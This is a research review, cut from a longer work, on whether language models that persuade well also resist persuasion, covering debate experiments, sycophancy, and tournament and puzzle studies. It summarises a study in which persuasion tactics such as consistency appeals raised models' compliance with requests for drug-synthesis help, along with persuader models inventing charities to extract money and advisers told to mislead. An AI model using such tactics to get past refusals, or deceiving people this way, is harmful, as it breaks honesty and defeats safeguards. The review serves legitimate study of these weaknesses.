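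As a debate proceeds, a model has more of its own arguments to continue from, along with its opponent's. Prasad and Nguyen, in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), asked debating models at each stage how likely they were to win. When a model debated a copy of itself, its average estimate rose from 64% at the opening to 75% at the close, although two equal opponents each have a 50% chance. Even when the models were told that the odds were exactly even, their average estimate rose from 50% to 57%.

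The models' growing confidence resembles that of the human debaters, but the researchers asked them a different question. Schwardmann and colleagues excluded each debater's own debate from the question so that the answer would reflect the strength of the case. A model predicting its own victory may be overrating its performance without changing its view of the motion. The experiment shows that a model can become more sure of itself after reading a series of counterarguments, but not that it comes to believe what it argued. It also tested only models from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

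### Whether the shift does harm

Suppose GPT-4o has just argued that Eugen Roth worked in Paris, and that doing so has made it lean towards that answer. It will then be easier to persuade of Paris and harder to persuade of Munich, the right answer. If it had argued for Munich, both effects would have been reversed, which would have been an improvement. Self-persuasion therefore lowers resistance to misleading arguments only when the model has argued for a wrong answer, and in that case it also makes the model harder to correct.

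The debating competitions allow a rough estimate of the overall cost when chance picks the side. Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accurate beliefs with a lottery whose odds depended on the stated probability *p* and on the truth *R*, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

chance of winning the prize = 1 − (R − p)²

A debater who gives a true statement a probability of 60% has an 84% chance of the prize. At the online tournaments, the gap between the two sides was 7.8 points, which puts each side about 4 points from the middle. If the debater draws the side that the statement helps, the estimate rises to 64% and the chance of the prize to 87.0%. On the other side, the estimate drops to 56% and the chance to 80.6%. The average of the two chances is 83.8%, a loss of less than 0.2 points, because a small push in a random direction helps almost as much as it hurts.

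The debaters did worse than that. Their chance of winning was about 65.5%, compared with 69.3% for the adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side to argue. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute the difference to self-deception. If every debater had shifted by 4 points, that would explain only about a twenty-fifth of the difference. Either some debaters shifted much further than the average, or the adjudicators knew more, which is plausible because competitions choose them for their experience.

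Moving away from one's own view is sometimes an improvement. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) told 50 students that they would write an essay on whether college should offer a general education or prepare students for a career. He assigned their sides at random. Before writing, the students judged whether each of ten short arguments was valid, and Greenwald scored their judgments from −10 (favouring general education throughout) to +10 (favouring career preparation throughout).

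The two camps were 7.95 points apart among students who expected to defend their own opinion, and 5.44 apart in a comparison group with no essay to prepare. Among students who expected to argue against their own opinion, the gap was only 1.70, and neither camp significantly favoured its own side or the assigned one. Expecting to argue the other side had removed most of the usual bias.

Greenwald's students never wrote their essays, so the result only covers preparing to argue. Greenwald also did not establish which of the ten arguments were good. A student who accepts equal numbers from both sides is less partisan, but might still accept the wrong ones. Greenwald suspected that the effect would not appear on familiar issues, where people already have objections ready. This limit could matter a good deal for language models, since most public disputes are familiar to them.

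### Skill in the service of a mistake

Greenwald's other students, who were preparing to defend what they already thought, were further apart than the comparison group, though the difference could be due to chance. People who are better at arguing might move even further apart, because finding fault with an unwelcome argument takes skill. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge as laboratory evidence that meeting opposing views can harden people's existing views.

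*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on the role of skill. Participants saw a table of results in which the obvious reading was wrong. For example, with invented figures, suppose 200 of 300 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 80 of 100 who didn't. More people recovered with the cream than without it, but their recovery rate was lower (67% against 80%), so the figures count against the cream. People who were good with numbers solved the problem more often when it concerned a treatment for skin rash. When the same kind of data concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns, being good with numbers helped much less reliably and mainly brought people's answers closer to their politics.

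Kahan thought that numerate people do the harder calculation when the obvious reading threatens a belief their group holds, and stop at that reading when it suits them. A capable model could do the same by examining an objection to its answer more strictly than it examined the answer.

Other researchers have struggled to find the effect. One team reported general signs of motivated reasoning, but these did not increase with numeracy. In emails published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan argued that this study should not count as a failed replication because its design, number of participants, and spread of numeracy and political views differed from the original's. Kahan's team also reported the pattern again in a large online sample. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several further studies, including one in which Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested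 746 Western Europeans on immigration policy. It also cites a 2023 study by Stagnaro and colleagues that took the complaints about earlier replications into account and still found no effect.

Even where the pattern appears, prior knowledge could explain it. Suppose one reader has good grounds to think the odds are 4 to 1 that a gun ban reduces crime, and a second reader thinks they are 1 to 4. Both then see a study whose results are three times as probable if the ban increases crime. The first reader's odds should fall to 4 to 3 and the second's to 1 to 12. Both have given the study its full weight, and they still disagree about the ban. A reader who answers from this overall view, instead of from the table alone, will look partisan. Rechecking a surprising result more carefully than an expected one is also sensible, and numerate people benefit more from doing so. Kahan's participants had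 to say what the data showed, so some of these answers were still wrong, but the mistake needn't come from loyalty to a group.

Motivated defence would leave resistance, as defined here, intact or even stronger, because a model that argues well for its existing answers keeps the correct ones when they are challenged. But it loses the ability to accept correction when it is wrong.

### Compliance as a common cause

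The remaining explanation is specific to how developers train models. After the first stage of training, they usually reward the responses that people prefer, and people tend to like responses that do what they asked. A model trained this way will argue for Paris on request. When a user later insists that Roth worked in Paris, the claim comes in a user message, just as an instruction would, and agreeing is again the obliging response. On this explanation, the same habit of obliging users would lead the model both to argue on request and to give in, and skill at arguing would not itself weaken its resistance.

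Compliance can also inflate a persuasion score, because a model that refuses to argue for a false claim persuades nobody of it, however good its arguments would have been. Among several models, the more compliant ones would then tend to score higher as persuaders and be easier to persuade. This would be enough to produce the "persuader-persuadable duality" that *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* reported.

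Research on bullshit, meaning talk that aims to impress or get by with little concern for whether it is true, offers a loose human parallel. *You can't bullshit a bullshitter (or can you?)*, by Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang, reports three studies with 826 people. Those who more often bullshitted to impress or persuade were also more susceptible to several kinds of misleading information, and differences in cognitive ability and analytic thinking did not account for the link. People who bullshitted to evade awkward questions were not more susceptible. The University of Waterloo's *Research shows that people who BS are more likely to fall for BS* attributes the link to persuasive bullshitters assuming that whatever sounds profound is profound, in which case the same indifference to substance would shape both what they say and what they accept.

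This need not contradict the finding of Wright, Berry and Bird that good liars are good at spotting lies, because Littrell and colleagues measured how often people bullshit, while Wright and colleagues measured how well people lie. Someone who bullshits constantly and convinces nobody would score high in the first study and low in the second. How often someone bullshits is closer to a model's willingness to argue any position than to its skill at arguing, so the bullshitting result is better evidence for a common cause than for skill weakening resistance.

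A compliant model should accept good and bad arguments alike, even on topics it has never argued about, which the other explanations don't predict. The small Llama model that gave up nearly all its answers, right or wrong, fits this prediction. Making such a model less compliant should make it more resistant to arguments but less open to correction. The title of a paper on models that go along with a group, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), states a trade-off of this kind.

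Other models yield more selectively than the explanation implies. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than about 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini did so at 40–50%. On a question about green energy, both models also switched more easily in one direction than in the other, so the content of the answer mattered as well as the pressure. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) reports that a Llama model seemed more susceptible than other models to claims with an anti-establishment slant on widely debated topics. We would not expect these patterns if the models simply yielded to whoever was speaking.

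These are mostly older models, and the one comparison with a newer generation gives the explanation little support. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-4o wrote persuasive messages for wrong positions on moral questions, some close to the correct answer and some far from it. On average, the messages changed the probability of the answer they supported by no more than 7 percentage points, both for GPT-4o and for the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-4o had accepted a claim about Roth from a scholar it had itself invented, so how much it yields varies by setting.

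If compliance is why models sometimes yield, training a model to persuade won't necessarily make it easier to persuade. That would depend on whether the training examples also teach it to say no, which the dialogues used to fine-tune Qwen3-8B hardly did.

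## The case that the two are separate abilities

The third view is that training can build the two abilities independently, so a model can become better at persuading without any change in how well it judges arguments.

Suppose the training text includes an opinion piece in favour of a bridge toll. Training makes the model better at predicting each next word of the piece, whether or not the argument is sound. The model therefore has to learn how such pieces usually go: an anecdote, a statistic, an expert, a small concession. Noticing that the statistic doesn't support the conclusion would help only if it made the next words easier to predict, and writers seldom point out their own mistakes. Later training rewards text that people approve of, and people can approve of a persuasive essay without checking it. A model can also learn to judge arguments from the rebuttals and reviews in its training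 text, but it may learn much more from one kind of text, persuasive or critical, than from the other.

### Writing well without understanding

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) turned this idea into a hypothesis about how models differ from people. A person who can write like an expert almost always understands the subject, but a model learns directly from expert text and might skip that step. Write *g* for how well someone generates responses in a task *t*, and *u* for how well they understand such responses. The hypothesis is that

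if g(person, t) = g(model, t), then u(person, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including ones for dialogue, summaries and everyday reasoning. For each task, the models wrote responses that crowd workers judged for correctness, and separately picked the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than people at picking. Both models did so on 7. In a summarization task, GPT-4 always picked correctly when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when their errors were hard to spot, while people's accuracy stayed high.

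The researchers also questioned the models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then said they had sketched only one design. People who read the models' texts answered such questions more accurately than the models did. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people would answer almost perfectly about their own writing.

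They suggest several causes besides the training objective. A model learns from many authors at once, which may favour getting the style right over the details. It has also seen so many solved problems that it can reuse a solution where a person would have to reason. Developers may also favour designs that generate well, because people find generating harder and will pay more for it.

Writing a response is a less strict test than picking one, because many written responses are acceptable but a picker has to find a particular one. Crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones for their length and elegance. Those qualities would also help a model persuade, but they don't require the ability to spot a subtle error. The models date from 2023, so their scores are badly out of date.

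### Where judging is easier

More recent work mostly finds the opposite gap. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that studies comparing the two tasks repeatedly find checking a solution easier than generating one. Developers rely on this when they have a model produce many answers and then select the best.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) studies how this gap develops by fine-tuning eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they soon stopped producing the old ones but could still confirm many of them. Models retrained on sentences that replaced the old answer with a new one gave the new answer to open questions, but confirmed both answers when someone proposed them.

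The retrained models show that training can change what a model writes more than it changes what the model accepts. Such a model would tell one user the right answer, then agree with the next user who proposed the outdated one.

Larger models show the gap too. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right final score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.0. More reasoning did not close the gap.

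The difficulty of judging depends on what the model has to judge. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models picked the right option from a list far more easily than they verified a single answer. Verifying a single answer was about as hard as producing one, and smaller models were worse at verifying. A model being persuaded usually has the harder task of verifying, because it reads one claim with one argument for it. A software-testing study cited in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found that models were better at writing rules for a program's correct output than at telling which rules were right. Nobody tried to mislead the models in any of these tasks, so the tasks measure only part of what resistance requires.

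### Lazy arguers, strict judges

People also seem to judge arguments better than they produce them. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. Listeners who can check a speaker's reasons can accept good information even from someone they distrust. According to this theory, speakers look for points that favour their own side and don't work hard on them. The theory predicts that listeners are more demanding, since a bad argument could mislead them, but still open to a good one.

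The laziness makes sense in a conversation. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier imagines a couple, Sarah and Martin, choosing between two apartments. Martin argues that the one in Brooklyn would shorten his commute. Sarah could raise many objections, and waiting to hear which one she raises takes Martin less effort than preparing for all of them.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested whether people judge an argument more strictly when they think someone else made it. They had 237 people solve five logic problems and explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and explanation supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers secretly switched the labels, presenting the participant's own answer and explanation as the other person's and a different answer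 as the participant's. Just under half of the participants reported no switch. Of these, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers but only 41% of those for valid ones.

A second experiment measured how critical 174 people were while writing arguments. They first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could revise the answer. Those who later missed the switch kept 76% of their valid answers and 80% of their invalid ones, so writing an argument did not help them find their mistakes. When they saw the same arguments presented as a stranger's, they accepted 57% of the arguments for valid answers and 31% of those for invalid ones. If keeping an answer counts as accepting the argument for it, their ability to tell valid from invalid answers (d′) rose from about −0.1 to 0.7.

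Some of that improvement may have a simpler cause. After the switch, participants had two answers to compare, one of which was always valid. That is easier than checking a single answer. People who had solved the problem were also more likely to notice the switch, so a larger share of the remaining group had got it wrong.

How strictly people judge an argument also depends on whether they disagree with it. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, people judged fallacies about topics such as cannabis and nuclear power. They were more lenient towards fallacies that supported their own view, and in nine of ten comparisons their attitudes predicted their judgments better than measures of their thinking skills did.

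A single ability could also explain these results. Mercier and Sperber describe one mechanism that both represents arguments and evaluates their strength. Trouche and colleagues' participants could evidently find flaws they had missed while writing, so they had the ability but did not apply it to their own work.

Language models have a similar weakness. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often missed an error in their own output but corrected the identical error in text from outside. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that the average "blind spot rate" was 64.5% for 14 open models without a separate reasoning stage. The rate measures how much less often models corrected an error when it was their own. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made models more likely to correct it, so *Self-Correction Bench* describes the ability to self-correct as "latent rather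 than absent". This weakness can't explain why GPT-4o accepted its own message about Eugen Roth, because GPT-4o received the message as someone else's, which should have made it stricter.

### Persuading without working out what the listener thinks

The protective view assumes that learning to persuade teaches a model how arguments work on a listener. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Theory of mind is the ability to understand others' behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. Planning with it means finding out those beliefs and wants, then using them to choose what to say.

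In the game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The listener lacks four facts about the proposals. Learning two of them would win the listener over, but learning all four would lead the listener to choose a proposal that neither side started with. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others, depending on what the listener knows and values. The persuader can see this information in the "revealed" condition but has to ask for it in the "hidden" condition.

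The first listener was a computer program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and changed its choice only when new facts justified it. People then played the listener, at first with assigned values and later with their own. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

| Listener | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
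| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Revealing facts at random would persuade the program at most 7.5% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance in the hidden condition. Against people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, but its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed condition. The 94% figure comes from 18 games. With assigned values hidden, o3 asked fewer than one question every two games about what the listener knew or wanted, but it still succeeded about half the time. The program would have accepted only 2% of those attempts.

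A model's success at persuading people is therefore weak evidence that it understands them. Human listeners often volunteered what the persuader needed to know, and some may have chosen the persuader's proposal because they lost nothing by doing so. Listeners with assigned values almost never chose worse than the program would have, so o3 wasn't generally winning by misleading them.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether persuading and judging are separate abilities, because o3 never took the listener's role. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 might also have failed because it has trouble planning over several steps or dealing with a partner that gives no information unless asked. When o3 could see the program's information and preferences, it was much better than people at working out which facts would change the program's choice. A listener could use the same skill to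 notice what a persuader is leaving out.

### What persuades people and what persuades models

If different things persuade people and models, a model that learns to persuade people may learn little about its own weaknesses. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared what persuades each, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply.

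Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, and is 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The models' kappas with the real posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Long replies and links persuaded both people and models, but people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, and models by replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. Models also gave more weight to credentials and personal experience than people did. They seemed less moved by emotion, though only 1% of the replies relied on emotion alone.

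The low agreement partly reflects how unpredictable individual posters are. No other people judged the same replies, so it is hard to say what kappa a good human judge would reach. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so the differences aren't just noise. However, the models were role-playing someone else and wrote no arguments themselves, so the study can't show whether their skill as persuaders matched their judgment.

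Chen and colleagues also asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, and all eight became harder to persuade. The change was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had been one of the most persuadable models. As the poster, it accepted 84% of the replies that had persuaded the real poster and 75% of those that had not. As an observer, it accepted 24% and 17%. Its ability to tell the two kinds of reply apart (d′) barely changed, from 0.3 to 0.2, but its threshold for accepting a reply (c) rose from −0.84 to +0.83. Here d′ measures how well the model recognizes what persuaded a person, which is different from recognizing a sound argument. Because the role affected susceptibility this much, a comparison of persuasiveness with susceptibility could give quite different results depending on the role researchers give the persuadee.

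### Naming a tactic and giving in to it

Almost any current model can explain how flattery or an appeal to authority works. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tactics still affect models that reason before answering. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated drugs, which the models sometimes refused. For each of seven classic principles of influence, they compared a prompt that used the principle with a similar one that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in total.

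The principles raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was significant in 19. An appeal to consistency with earlier behaviour had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, while flattery raised it only from 19% to 26%. Sometimes a model named the tactic in its reasoning, writing for example "The user is trying to butter me up".

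Knowing about these tactics clearly didn't make the models immune, which is a problem for a simple version of the protective view, but it may still have helped. The quoted remark comes from the flattery condition, where the effect was among the smallest. Comparing conversations in which a model named the tactic with those in which it didn't would show whether recognition made a difference. In an earlier study, an older model without a reasoning stage yielded much more, with compliance rising from 33.4% to 72.1%, but the requests in that study were easier to grant.

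Meincke and colleagues think that the models absorbed human responses to social pressure from their training text, and that human feedback then rewarded them for cooperating. This resembles the compliance explanation, and it doesn't require persuading and resisting to be separate abilities. The study didn't measure how well the three models persuade, so it can't show whether the better persuaders resisted more. It also measured whether the models did as asked, which a model can do without accepting any claim as true.

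### Two abilities, one source?

A weak correlation between two abilities suggests that they are separate, but a gap in level doesn't. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on writing arguments and 40, 50 and 60 on judging them. Each is 20 points worse at judging, yet the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, as they would be if both abilities depended on the same knowledge. The more relevant finding in *The Generative AI Paradox* is that the correlation across tasks between writing the right response and picking it was weaker for GPT-4 than for people. *AREG* also found a weak correlation between persuading and resisting, though in only eight models.

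One ability changing while the other stays the same would be stronger evidence, and Davidson and colleagues seem to have found this. But a single store of knowledge could produce all their results. Suppose a model holds each possible answer with a certain strength. It produces the strongest answer, but it confirms any answer whose strength exceeds a threshold. A newly learned fact can pass the threshold before it is strong enough to produce, and a fading one can stay above it after the model has stopped producing it. After retraining, the model produces the new answer because it is the strongest, but confirms both because the old one still passes the threshold. Davidson and colleagues also found that the gap between producing and confirming usually closes when a model has seen a fact often enough.

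If arguing and judging share a source in this way, a model should get better at both when training teaches it more about the subject or about what makes an argument sound. Training that only makes its writing longer, more fluent or more confident could make it more persuasive without changing how it judges arguments.

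## Do more persuasive models resist persuasion better?

If arguing and judging depend on the same knowledge, models that persuade well should usually resist persuasion well too. Sakhawat and Sadab looked for this pattern in January 2026 with *AREG*, the game in which a persuader tries to talk another model out of 100 dollars. Eight models played every other model five times in each role, for 280 games in total. Each model ended with one rating for getting money and another for keeping it:

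| Model | Persuasion rating | Rank | Resistance rating | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1428 | 1 | 1609 | 5 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1415 | 2 | 1644 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1405 | 3 | 1620 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1393 | 4 | 1600 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1392 | 5 | 1694 | 1 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1390 | 6 | 1646 | 2 | 16 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1357 | 7 | 1502 | 8 | 1 |
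| Qwen3 Next 80B | 1354 | 8 | 1550 | 7 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* models and a difference *d* between each model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squares in the last column add up to 56, so ρ = 1 − 336/504 = 0.33. The p-value is 0.42, which means that if the two abilities were unrelated, 42% of tournaments between eight models would produce a correlation at least this far from zero.

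Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that persuading and resisting are "empirically dissociated". Eight models are too few to support this. A standard approximation gives the range of true correlations that fit the data. It converts ρ to a scale on which the sampling error has a known size, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts back:

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)) = 0.35

0.35 ± 1.96/√(8 − 3) = −0.53 to 1.22

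ρ = −0.49 to 0.84

The game results are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a very strong positive one. Even if the true correlation were 0.6, a tournament of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time.

The estimate also depends on small chance differences and on how the correlation is calculated. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Grok are within three points of one another as persuaders, and a persuader would typically gain about 19 points from a single game in which it got all 100 dollars. If the three had finished in the order GPT-5.2, Grok, Gemini, ρ would have been 0.55. The Pearson correlation, which uses the ratings instead of the ranks, is 0.63. Ranking the models by the average amounts they took and lost gives 0.57. Correcting for the fact that no model played itself lowers this to 0.50, since GPT-5.2, for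 instance, never had to ask the toughest holder (itself) for money.

However, the positive correlation comes entirely from two models, Mixtral and Qwen3, which were the worst two in both roles. Among the other six, ρ is −0.54. DeepSeek, the best persuader, was second worst of these six at keeping money, and GPT-5.2, the best at keeping it, was second worst at getting it. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship.

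### Why every model seems better at resisting

The scoring makes a gap between each model's two ratings almost inevitable, though Sakhawat and Sadab describe the gap as a defensive advantage. They state in slides for a 2026 workshop that the rating of the model holding the money depends on the share it keeps, so that model loses every point the persuader gains. Because all ratings start at 1500, the average persuasion rating (1392) is as far below 1500 as the average resistance rating (1608) is above it.

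When ratings start out equal, persuaders as a group gain points only if they average more than 50 dollars per game, and they averaged about 20. If the formula had treated a 20-dollar gift as a draw, the average gap would have been close to zero.

The conversations give better evidence of how models resist. Holders that asked for proof or credentials tended to keep more of their money (ρ = 0.38). Asking for proof was sensible because the persuaders invented people, organisations and stories of distress. Holders that flatly refused tended to lose slightly more (−0.14), but this may be because holders under heavy pressure had more occasions to refuse. Persuaders that appealed to authority tended to gain less, although such appeals had convinced GPT-4o that Eugen Roth worked in Paris.

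If skill at arguing helps a model resist arguments, a model that can invent a charity should also think to ask for a charity's credentials. A simple test is whether the better persuaders ask for proof more often when they hold the money.

### Facts, opinions and longer conversations

Bozdag and colleagues tested how well models persuade and resist persuasion, using 961 opinions, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions, such as that Canada is part of the United Kingdom. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both beat Claude 3 Haiku by about 30%. But GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama, so models that argue equally well can differ greatly in how well they resist false claims.

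The models' ranking as persuaders stayed much the same across settings, but their ranking by how easily they were persuaded changed. When the persuader could send only one message in favour of an opinion, Llama-3.3-70B was the easiest model to persuade and GPT-4o was comparatively resistant. When the persuader could send up to four messages, Claude 3 Haiku became the easiest to persuade, and GPT-4o was easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On false claims, both GPT models were again far more resistant than the rest.

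The correlation between persuasiveness and susceptibility therefore depends on which claims a researcher chooses. On factual claims, GPT-4o is good at both persuading and resisting persuasion, which appears to support the view that skill at arguing protects a model. On matters of opinion, in longer conversations, it seems persuasive but fairly easy to persuade. Only the factual result measures resistance, because a model that changes its mind about lab-grown meat isn't necessarily making a mistake.

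Some of the apparent persuasion came from unstable opinions, which can make a model seem to have changed its mind after reading any message. When Bozdag and colleagues repeatedly asked Llama-3.1-8B for its opinion, its most frequent answer matched the one it had given at the start of the experiment in only 16% of cases. For the other four models they checked, the figure was between 57% and 75%.

The two roles also affected each other within a conversation. Bozdag and colleagues noticed that some persuadees reported growing agreement with a false claim, but rejected it when asked for a final decision. They attribute this to the persuadee changing the persuader's mind, so that the persuadee was agreeing with the persuader's new position rather than the original claim. A persuader therefore needs some resistance to keep arguing its case. This could make persuasion and resistance scores correlate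 even if skill at arguing didn't help a model judge arguments.

### The evidence that good persuaders are easy to persuade

The master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* reached the opposite conclusion from the view that skill at arguing protects a model from persuasion. In its experiment, nine small models, with up to about 14 billion weights, played 18 invented people. A model playing one person, such as a Ghanaian fisherman or a Russian AI researcher, wrote a persuasive paragraph about a propaganda statement. A model playing a different person answered five questions about the statement before and after reading the paragraph.

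Mistral-Nemo was the best persuader and Phi-3-mini the third best, and they were also the two easiest models to persuade. The thesis suggests that some models have a flexible way of reasoning that makes them both inventive and receptive. But the full rankings hardly support a general rule:

| Model | Rank as persuader | Rank in resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 1 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 3 |
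| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9 | 7 |

The rank correlation between persuading and resisting was −0.22, but Llama-3.1-8B was near the top in both roles, and the worst persuader, Qwen1.5-7B, was also among the easiest to persuade. The models differed much less as persuaders than as listeners. The best persuader moved its listeners only about 26% further than the worst, whereas the most persuadable listener moved about six times as far as the least persuadable.

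A bigger problem is the way the thesis measured persuasion. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* by measuring how far each lies from their average *M*:

JSD = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The formula gives the same result if *P* and *Q* change places, so it measures the size of a change but not its direction. A listener therefore scores as persuaded whether it accepts an argument, reacts against it, or changes its answers only because the prompt has an extra paragraph. Phi-3-mini may have been easy to persuade, or any added text may have shifted its answers. Adding a control paragraph on an unrelated subject would help distinguish these possibilities.

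Ju and colleagues, who measured success by whether the listener gave the false answer, also found signs that better persuaders are less resistant. The two best persuaders among their four models, Falcon-3-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, were the easiest to persuade, and GPT-4o was by far the most resistant. The paper's introduction describes Falcon as highly resistant, which contradicts its detailed results. Llama-3.1-8B persuaded poorly, which Ju and colleagues attribute to its conservative safety mechanisms.

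This fits the compliance explanation, since the same caution may help a model reject falsehoods from others. The four models also argued against themselves, which pushes the two scores apart. Four models are too few to settle the question, because they can be ordered in only 24 ways, and two unrelated rankings will match perfectly or be exact opposites one time in twelve by chance.

### Good and bad advice in a puzzle

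Unlike the measures described so far, the score in *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) also gives a model credit for accepting good arguments. The study used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. One model played while another gave advice. The adviser received the correct solution, so that its success would depend on how it communicated and not on whether it could solve the puzzle. It was told either to help the player or to make it fail.

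The persuasion score is the share of cases in which the adviser changed the outcome as instructed, leaving out cases where the player would have reached that outcome anyway. The score for vigilance, meaning the ability to judge which advice to use and which to discard, is

vigilance = (good advice used + bad advice ignored − good advice ignored − bad advice followed) / cases counted

It runs from −1 to 1. A player that accepts everything or rejects everything can't reach the top score if it faces both kinds of advice. The study tested five models on ten puzzles:

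| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Persuasion | Vigilance | Vigilance, bad advice only | Vigilance after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.70 | 0.16 | −0.40 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.70 | 0.03 | −0.42 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 0.46 | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 0.64 | −0.42 | −0.52 | −0.06 |

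Robinson and colleagues call puzzle-solving, persuasion and vigilance "dissociable", but the statistical tests they report seem to cover only whether puzzle-solving predicts the other two. In the table, persuasion and vigilance have a rank correlation of 0.87, which drops to 0.30 if both scores count only misleading advice. With five models, even 0.87 isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the two rankings would be.

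Vigilance is most clearly distinct from skill at the puzzle. Grok 4 Fast could solve almost every puzzle alone, so it only had to ignore a misleading adviser, but it failed about three quarters of the time. It had the knowledge it needed and didn't use it. On the protective view, a model could likewise fail to use its knowledge of persuasion.

If this idea is right, a warning should help good persuaders more than poor ones, and the last column comes close to a test of that. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest persuader, gained almost nothing from the warning, as predicted. But DeepSeek-R1 also gained almost nothing. Gemini, which was as persuasive as DeepSeek-R1, improved from 0.03 to 0.63. The researchers gave the warning only to players with a misleading adviser, so we don't know whether a warned Gemini would also have rejected good advice.

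Claude's low persuasion score may not reflect a lack of skill. When told to mislead the player, it sometimes hinted at the correct solution instead. GPT-5 usually tried to lead the player into a position where the puzzle could no longer be solved, which was the most effective approach.

### Deceiving and detecting deception

Studies of hidden-role games include more models, though they test lying more than arguing. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games with 18 models popular in April 2025. In each game, seven models played the crew of a spaceship, but two were secretly impostors who tried to kill the others. The crewmates had jobs to finish around the ship. When someone found a body or called a meeting, the players discussed their suspicions and voted to throw somebody out.

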